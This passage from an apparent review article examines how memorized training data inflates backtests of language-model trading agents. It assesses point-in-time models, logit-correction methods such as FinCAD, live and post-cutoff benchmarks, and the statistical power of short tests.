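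The gap was wider when He and colleagues asked models directly whether headlines were favourable. ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for Llama 3.2 3B. They infer that at least 54% of the apparent predictability (0.95 / 1.76) remains without leakage. But Llama 3.2 1B, also an ordinary model, had a ratio of only 0.38. Differences in ability can therefore outweigh any benefit from memory, so comparing unrelated models does not isolate the effect of leakage.

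They also ran every yearly version of ChronoGPT-Instruct over the whole period. The final version, whose training data covered the most about the outcomes, did not consistently perform best. This is better evidence that the bias was small, at least for models that retain so little of their training data.

The results conflict most directly for PIT-4B. Yan and colleagues report the 40.1-point premium for this model family, but *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* used the same family to build monthly portfolios from news embeddings between 2014 and May 2020 and found that the clean versions had Sharpe ratios close to the final version's. After instruction tuning, the clean versions earned an alpha of 11.34% a year over the final one. Leakage cannot explain a result in that direction, so luck or other differences between the versions must have had a large effect.

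Part of the disagreement comes from the premium formula, since the simple before-and-after differences in Yan and colleagues' results are also fairly small. The use of embeddings may matter too, because a regression on embeddings can use a remembered price jump only if the embeddings represent remembered gains consistently, while a model that labels headlines can use the jump directly. The two PIT tests also cover different years, and one predicts daily returns while the other predicts monthly ones.

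A small effect in these studies does not mean that a backtest of a frontier agent is safe. The point-in-time models have at most about 4 billion parameters and store few financial facts. A frontier agent's model stores far more, and any of the agent's many decisions about the same company could draw on them.

### Subtracting memory from an answer

Some researchers try to suppress a large model's memory while it is answering. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, so changing the scores changes what the model is likely to write.

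Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use this in a method called FinCAD, which runs the model on two prompts at once. The context prompt contains the market data for the decision date. The memory prompt names the same share, date and task but contains no data, and is designed to bring out what the model remembers. FinCAD then calculates:

new score = (1 + *α*) × context score − *α* × memory score

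Here *α* is the strength of the correction, not a return above a benchmark. Suppose the context scores are 2 for "buy" and 1 for "sell", which gives a 73% chance of buying if these are the only options. The memory scores are 3 and 0. With *α* = 0.5, the new scores are:

- buy: 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- sell: 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

The chance of buying falls to 50% because the model's memory favored buying more strongly than its reading of the data did.

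A search program looks for a good memory prompt by testing different instructions on up to 200 cases from 2005 to 2015. Each case gives a share and a date and asks whether the price rose or fell over the next 63 trading days. The program keeps the instruction that produces the most correct answers. For three of the five models in the main test, this was the starting instruction, which told the model to recall what it knew about the company and predict the outcome. The program based its final choice on at most 40 cases, so luck could easily have affected it.

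FinCAD also sets *α* separately for each share and date. The model completes a sentence saying whether the share rose or fell after that date, and FinCAD measures how certain the model is. The correction is strong only if the model is more certain than usual for that share and its certainty about the share varies from date to date. Constant certainty suggests a general opinion of the company, which FinCAD is meant to preserve.

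### What FinCAD changes

Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each trading Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon shares in separate accounts from 2010 to 2020. On average, Starling-7B's accounts ended 67.1% lower with FinCAD than without it, the largest correction of the five models. Qwen2.5-14B's accounts ended 45.4% lower and Phi-4's 19.1% lower, while Llama 3.1 8B's ended 26.5% higher.

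A fall in returns does not show that FinCAD removed memory. Without FinCAD, all five of Qwen2.5-14B's accounts had already earned less than buying and holding the same shares. In the Nvidia account, $100,000 grew to $1.09 million without FinCAD and $237,000 with it, while buying and holding would have produced $1.38 million. These shares rose so much that any change causing the model to hold fewer of them would have lowered its returns.

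The average strength of the correction, *α*, fell from 0.68 in 2010–2012 to 0.03 in 2019 for Phi-4 and from 0.63 to zero for Llama. It rose only for Qwen2.5-14B. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled recent years better than distant ones. If these models do too, *α* should have risen for all of them. The certainty that FinCAD measures may therefore reflect something other than memory.

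In 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs, FinCAD changed the results little. The final values of the three larger models' accounts stayed within $8,000 of the uncorrected ones. Phi-4's were identical because *α* was zero every day. This shows that the correction usually switched off when there were no memorized outcomes to correct for, but not that it is harmless when switched on. A better control would apply the correction strengths from 2010–2020 to the 2025 test and check whether returns fell just as much.

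FinCAD's correction also did not always switch off when the model had no outcomes to suppress. In a further test on six smaller companies, Qwen2.5-14B's accounts for 2025 ended 21.0% higher on average with FinCAD than without it.

When the models always wrote the most likely token, FinCAD left many of the trades unchanged, so Li and colleagues had the models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. They ran each condition only once, so chance adds to the uncertainty of the results.

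The most encouraging result is that FinCAD made the rankings of models in an earlier and a later period more similar. Li and colleagues had eleven models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and ranked them by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 and in 2025. Averaged over all groups of seven models, the rank correlation between the two periods was 0.779 without a correction and 0.846 with FinCAD. Hiding names lowered it to 0.547, and a stricter date instruction to 0.482. But the improvement with FinCAD disappeared when Qwen2.5-14B was left out, and the comparison covers only one fund and one later year.

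### Adjusting a large model with two small ones

Merchant and Levy take the correction from two small models instead of a second prompt. They train one on the information to forget and the other on information to keep, then adjust the large model's scores:

new score = large model's score + *α* × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

If a word is much more likely in the forget model than in the keep model, its score falls. Suppose we could train a twin of the large model without the unwanted information. The formula would exactly reproduce the twin's scores if they differed from the large model's by a fixed multiple of the difference between the small models' scores. Lopez-Lira and colleagues' proof made no assumption about how a model and its twin are related, but this method does, and the assumption is hard to check because nobody has the twin.

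Merchant and Levy tested the method on 41 company takeovers that Gemma 3 27B had memorized and the 4-billion-parameter version mostly had not. They trained the forget model on about half of the deals. They then told the large model that it was the end of the year before each deal and asked which companies the buyer might acquire. The adjusted model named the real targets significantly less often. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 77.94% to 77.58%.

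A list of known takeovers is much easier to suppress than everything that happened after a decision date. If the large model has memorized an event that is missing from the small models' training data, the small models' scores will hardly differ and the adjustment will not remove the memory. The small models must also predict answers in the same format as the large one. Merchant and Levy warn that if one model predicts a stock symbol where another predicts a company name, the adjustment can become noise.

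In their other financial test, they suppressed airline reports from 2014 to 2016 to stop old reputations from influencing a current choice of shares, not to remove look-ahead bias. The test shows that the method can change a model's preferences, but not that it can make a model from 2025 behave like one from 2014.

### Is the knowledge gone?

Neither method removes knowledge from the large model, because its weights stay the same. Setting *α* to zero restores the original answers. Other unlearning methods change the weights, for example by training a model to assign lower probability to listed passages. Li and colleagues point out that these methods need a list of what to forget and can damage related knowledge.

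Suppressing a model's memory would be enough for a backtest if the memory no longer affected any decision. FinCAD subtracts only what its memory prompt brings out, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that other memories may remain. A model might be unsure whether an airline's shares rose after a certain day in February 2020 but still remember that travel collapsed that spring. The correction would then be weak, and the model could still sell the shares because it remembers the collapse.

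Merchant and Levy found a similar limit when they replaced the small language models with counts of three-word sequences. The counts were very effective at stopping the large model from repeating a text word for word, but less effective at stopping it from answering questions about its content. An evaluator should therefore test suppression with questions worded differently from those used to tune it, and with decisions that depend on the outcome without mentioning it.

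Point-in-time model families could provide a stricter test. An evaluator could apply a suppression method to the 2024 version of PIT-4B and compare its decisions with those of the 2018 version on events from 2019. If the method works, the 2024 version should lose any advantage on outcomes that only it could have learned, and do no worse than the 2018 version on the rest. A method that passes this test might still fail on a frontier model, which has much more knowledge to suppress.

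## Does testing only on events after training solve the problem?

It is difficult to suppress what a model remembers, so many evaluators test only on events that the model cannot have learned about. They use either a post-cutoff test, which is a backtest limited to dates after the model's training data end, or a live test, in which they record each decision before the outcome occurs.

A live test rules out look-ahead leakage if the evaluator saves each decision before the outcome is known and fills each order at a later price, because no training text or web page can contain a future share price. A post-cutoff test runs after the outcomes are public. They are absent from the model's weights only if training ended when the developer says it did, and they can still reach the model through the data used in the test.

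STOCKBENCH tests models on events after their training cutoff. Chen and colleagues replayed March to June 2025 after the period had ended and collected news through a date-limited search, which can return articles edited after the date limit. Anyone who designs a test after the period it covers may also know which companies and prompts would have done well.

| Possible problem | Post-cutoff test | Live test |
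|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the training data | Removed if the training end date is right | Removed |
| Later information in the supplied data | Possible | Removed |
| Companies or prompts chosen with hindsight | Possible | Removed if the evaluator fixes them in advance |
| Missing costs or unrealistic prices | Possible | Possible unless the trades are real |
| Luck | Large in a short test | Large in a short test |

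### When does training end?

Developers train a model in stages, and the stated cutoff may describe only the first and largest collection of text. Later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or corrects faults, can include newer text. FutureSearch gives the example of a small update to a "June 2025" model, which could teach it who won that November's New York mayoral election if the new training examples included people discussing the result. The company has never seen this happen in its own tests.

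A provider can also change the model without changing the product name. If future models train continually on the news, as FutureSearch thinks they may, there will be no period left after training to replay.

Even published training cutoffs can disagree. The FutureSearch post puts the cutoff of Claude 4.5 Sonnet at July 2025 in one paragraph and June 2025 in another. *Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 a cutoff of July 2024 in its introduction and December 2024 in its list of models, a five-month difference that is longer than the whole STOCKBENCH test. The two dates may refer to different versions of the model.

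Recall questions and measured knowledge boundaries help, but they cannot settle whether a model remembers the test period. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69 for 2022 and 0.25 after the model's stated cutoff. The 95% interval for the later figure was −0.05 to 0.55, so the model may have remembered nothing about that period or a fair amount.

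The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff. Once a developer has published a model's weights, that copy's training data cannot change, so a test on later dates doesn't depend on the developer's account of the training. For a commercial model that runs on the provider's computers, the evaluator can only request a dated version and rely on the provider to leave it unchanged. STOCKBENCH would not meet the stricter release-date standard, because its Qwen3 models date from July 2025, after the test period had ended.

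### How long does a test have to run?

Starting after the release date makes the test clean but short, and a short test can rarely distinguish skill from luck. The *t*-statistic shows how short is too short. Let *m* be the average daily return above the risk-free rate, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of trading days. Then:

*t* = *m* / (*s* / √*n*)

A year has about 252 trading days, so the annual Sharpe ratio is (*m* / *s*) × √252. Putting this into the first formula gives:

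*t* ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

The table shows the Sharpe ratio a portfolio would need to reach the usual threshold of 2.

| Length of test | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 24 trading days | 6.5 |
| 50 trading days | 4.5 |
| 82 trading days | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 1.0 |
| 16 years | 0.5 |

The formula assumes that daily returns are independent, their average and volatility stay the same, and extreme days are rare. These assumptions often fail in real markets, so the true uncertainty can be larger.

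Four years is also optimistic for a portfolio whose true ratio is 1. Its *t*-statistic after four years would be 2 on average, so it would fall below 2 about half the time. The portfolio would need about eight years of returns to have an 80% chance of reaching 2.

A high *t*-statistic for the Sharpe ratio shows only that the portfolio probably earned more than the risk-free rate. To test for skill, the evaluator has to apply the same arithmetic to alpha, using its average and its volatility. Testing many models raises the bar further. If 21 models had no skill and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 2 by luck would be:

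1 − 0.977²¹ ≈ 38%

The true figure is probably lower for models that hold many of the same shares, but picking the best model from a large group still exaggerates that model's skill.

Developers replace their models long before four years have passed. In Wang's benchmark, the stated cutoff is July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Four years of clean data on the older model would run to the middle of 2029, but an evaluator who switched to the newer one would lose the first 11 months and start again. Published tests are often short too. Xu and colleagues found ten studies that used real market prices and gave full dates, and in eight of them the longest continuous test lasted less than a year.

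### What the short tests found

Three benchmarks from 2025 aimed to test trading agents live. Li and colleagues built DeepFund. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, and *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested the largest group of models. The table compares them with STOCKBENCH. None of the four deducted trading costs from its returns.

| Test | Dates in 2025 | Assets | Models |
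|---|---|---|---|
| STOCKBENCH | 3 March to 30 June | 20 large American companies | 13 |
| DeepFund | 17 March to 17 April | 5 large American companies | 9 |
| Agent Market Arena | 1 August to 30 September | Tesla, BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether | 5, each in 4 agents |
| LiveTradeBench | 18 August to 24 October | 15 American companies and 10 prediction markets | 21 |

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat buying and holding the 20 companies, but in their results eight of the 13 models did beat it. The margins were small, and returns varied a lot between runs. Kimi-K2 beat the benchmark by 1.5 percentage points on average, but its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which gives that average a standard error of about 1 point from variation between runs alone.

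The choice of months mattered more. In tests by Chen and colleagues, every agent did worse than the benchmark from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better than it from May to August, when the market rose. GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place to first between the two periods.

DeepFund's 24 trading days included the sharp fall in share prices after the American tariff announcements of April 2025. Grok 3 mini returned 1.1%, and the other eight models lost between 1.9% and 8.1%. Seven of the nine did better than the S&P 500, which fell 6.91%, but eight did worse than the buy-and-hold figure that Li and colleagues calculated for each model. Grok's Sharpe ratio of 0.51 gives a *t*-statistic of about 0.2, which is too small to be evidence of skill.

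Parts of DeepFund may not have been live. Li and colleagues list four models as released in April 2025, but trading began on 17 March. Unless they had early access, they must have run those models on the first weeks of trading afterwards, which would make that part a post-cutoff test. One of the four, GLM-4-Air, has no stated cutoff, so the published dates don't rule out that its training data included the outcomes of those weeks.

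In Agent Market Arena, each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold each asset. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently beat buy-and-hold, but their own table contradicts this. Of the 20 combinations of agent and model, the number that did better than buy-and-hold was:

- none on Tesla
- 2 on Bitcoin
- 5 on Ether
- 16 on BioMarin, whose shares fell

The best Tesla result had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, which mostly reflects two very good months for the stock. The ratio corresponds to a *t*-statistic of about 2.6, which looks significant, but buy-and-hold had a ratio of 6.00 and a higher return (46.88% against 40.83%).

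Testing on live data does not prevent other mistakes in an evaluation. In the study by Qian and colleagues, one of the four agents, HedgeFundAgent, had exactly the same return with all five language models on every asset, including −29.15% on Tesla. They attribute this stability to the agent's design, but it seems more likely that the language model's answers did not affect the trades, or that the table contains an error. The scoring formula is also questionable because it gives "hold" a return of zero, although the paper describes "hold" as keeping the current position.

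All 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on shares, with returns from 1.78% to 6.25%. The best, GPT-4.1, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.64, which over 50 trading days gives a *t*-statistic of only 1.2. The main results leave out a buy-and-hold return, so they do not show whether any model beat the market. On the prediction markets, where traders bet on events such as a recession, GPT-4.1 lost 33.69% and only four models made a profit.

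Yu and colleagues argue that the agents were not just guessing, because their returns fell when each decision took effect several days late. On prediction markets, the delay reduced returns by about 2%. On shares, a two-day delay slightly improved returns, so this test provides little evidence of skill at choosing shares.

*PortBench* (2026) ran an even shorter live test, with six models over 12 trading days in July 2026. Over that period, a portfolio would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9 to reach a *t*-statistic of 2. FutureSearch reports a stronger result from its own agents, which forecast the revenue, margins and payouts of every S&P 500 company on 5 August 2025. A simulated portfolio that bought the most undervalued shares and bet against the most overvalued had returned 26.6% by May 2026, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1.

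Over about nine months, that ratio gives a *t*-statistic of 2.7. But the company sells forecasts, and it does not mention trading costs in its post or say when it fixed the rules for turning forecasts into a portfolio. If it chose those rules after seeing some of the returns, the portfolio was not a live test, even though the forecasts were live.

### Forecasting statistics before their release

A live test can also score forecasts directly, without trades. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, LiveMacroEval, in which four agents with web search forecast 16 American economic statistics every hour until the official release. The releases ran from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026.

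When the agents kept forecasting for five days after a release, their answers jumped to the official figure. Recording the forecasts even slightly after the release would therefore have spoiled the test.

The main score gives more weight to statistics that move the stock market. Past data show how much share prices usually react when a figure differs from the consensus, the middle forecast in a Bloomberg survey of economists. Zhao and colleagues use this relation to turn each agent's forecast into a predicted market move around the release, then add up the squared errors:

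score = (consensus error − agent error) / (consensus error + agent error)

If the consensus error is 1.0 and the agent's is 0.9, the score is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.05. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie with the economists, and the other three agents scored below zero. An agent that repeated the consensus would score zero, so GPT-5's tie could come from copying. Zhao and colleagues ran three checks for copying and found no evidence of it.

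The agents made hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but 16 statistics over five months give at most 80 outcomes. In a related betting test, GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets on a single GDP figure, which provide far less evidence than bets on 1,423 separate events would. Similarly, trading 50 stocks on one day provides less evidence than 50 independent trades would, because a market-wide rise or fall affects most of the stocks together.

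### Combining a live test with an older model

*TradingMoE* adds small trained components to a language model with fixed weights and chooses among them as it processes market data. To check for memory leakage, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated portfolio of American shares from April to June 2026 using Qwen3.5-9B, which was released that March. They also repeated a test on ten cryptocurrencies in 2025 using Qwen2.5-7B, which came out in September 2024 and so cannot have learned anything about 2025.

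| Cryptocurrency test, 2025 | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TradingMoE with Qwen3.5-9B | +73.79% | 1.355 |
| TradingMoE with Qwen2.5-7B | +68.38% | 1.259 |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | −4.82% | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | −3.86% | −0.067 |
| Holding Bitcoin | −6.38% | 0.050 |

Both versions traded in the same market, so changed conditions cannot explain the difference in their returns. The older model earned most of what the newer one did, which is good evidence that memory of 2025 was not the main source of the return. But the 5.4-point gap doesn't measure the effect of memory, because the models also differ in ability and luck could have shifted either result by more than that.

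The rerun does not address input leakage. If Zhou and colleagues chose the ten coins with hindsight, both versions would have benefited. The rerun also does not establish skill. Despite the 68% return, a Sharpe ratio of 1.259 over one year gives a *t*-statistic of only about 1.3.

The largest Sharpe ratio in the study, 5.091, comes from a test on shares in the second half of 2023. Both Qwen models were released after that period, so rerunning the test with the older one would not rule out leakage. The live portfolio is the relevant check for shares, and Zhou and colleagues report that it beat the methods they compared it with. But it ran for only three months, so it would need a Sharpe ratio of 4 to reach a *t*-statistic of 2.

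### Old markets or clean data

Tests that use only events after training cover few market conditions. Agent Market Arena and LiveTradeBench ran during overlapping weeks of 2025, so they partly measure the same market. The reversal in STOCKBENCH between spring and summer shows how misleading results from one such period can be.

Older periods include crashes, recoveries and long declines, but testing on them usually involves more leakage of both kinds. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Holding them in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. In 2026 the same companies returned 11.4%, slightly less than the fund's 12.1%. The advantage in 2020 comes from knowing which companies would stay large.

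A rough calculation shows what an evaluator gains and loses by using old data. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1 / √years, which is 1.4 for a clean six-month test and 0.3 for a ten-year backtest. Suppose leakage adds 1 to the ratio in the backtest. Its typical error is then:

√(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04

The contaminated backtest would still tend to be closer to the truth than the clean test, unless leakage added more than about 1.4. But its narrow margin of error would be misleading, because the margin doesn't account for leakage and nobody knows how much to subtract. The clean test's wide margin reflects its real uncertainty. Leakage can also change how models rank, since some have memorized more of the past than others.

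An evaluator can get a longer clean period by using an older model with published weights. By late 2026, more than two years of market data had accumulated since the release of Qwen2.5-7B, enough for a Sharpe ratio of about 1.4 to reach a *t*-statistic of 2. But a good result would apply to a model that few investors would still choose. FutureSearch considers the loss of quality from using a previous-generation model too drastic for its own forecasts.
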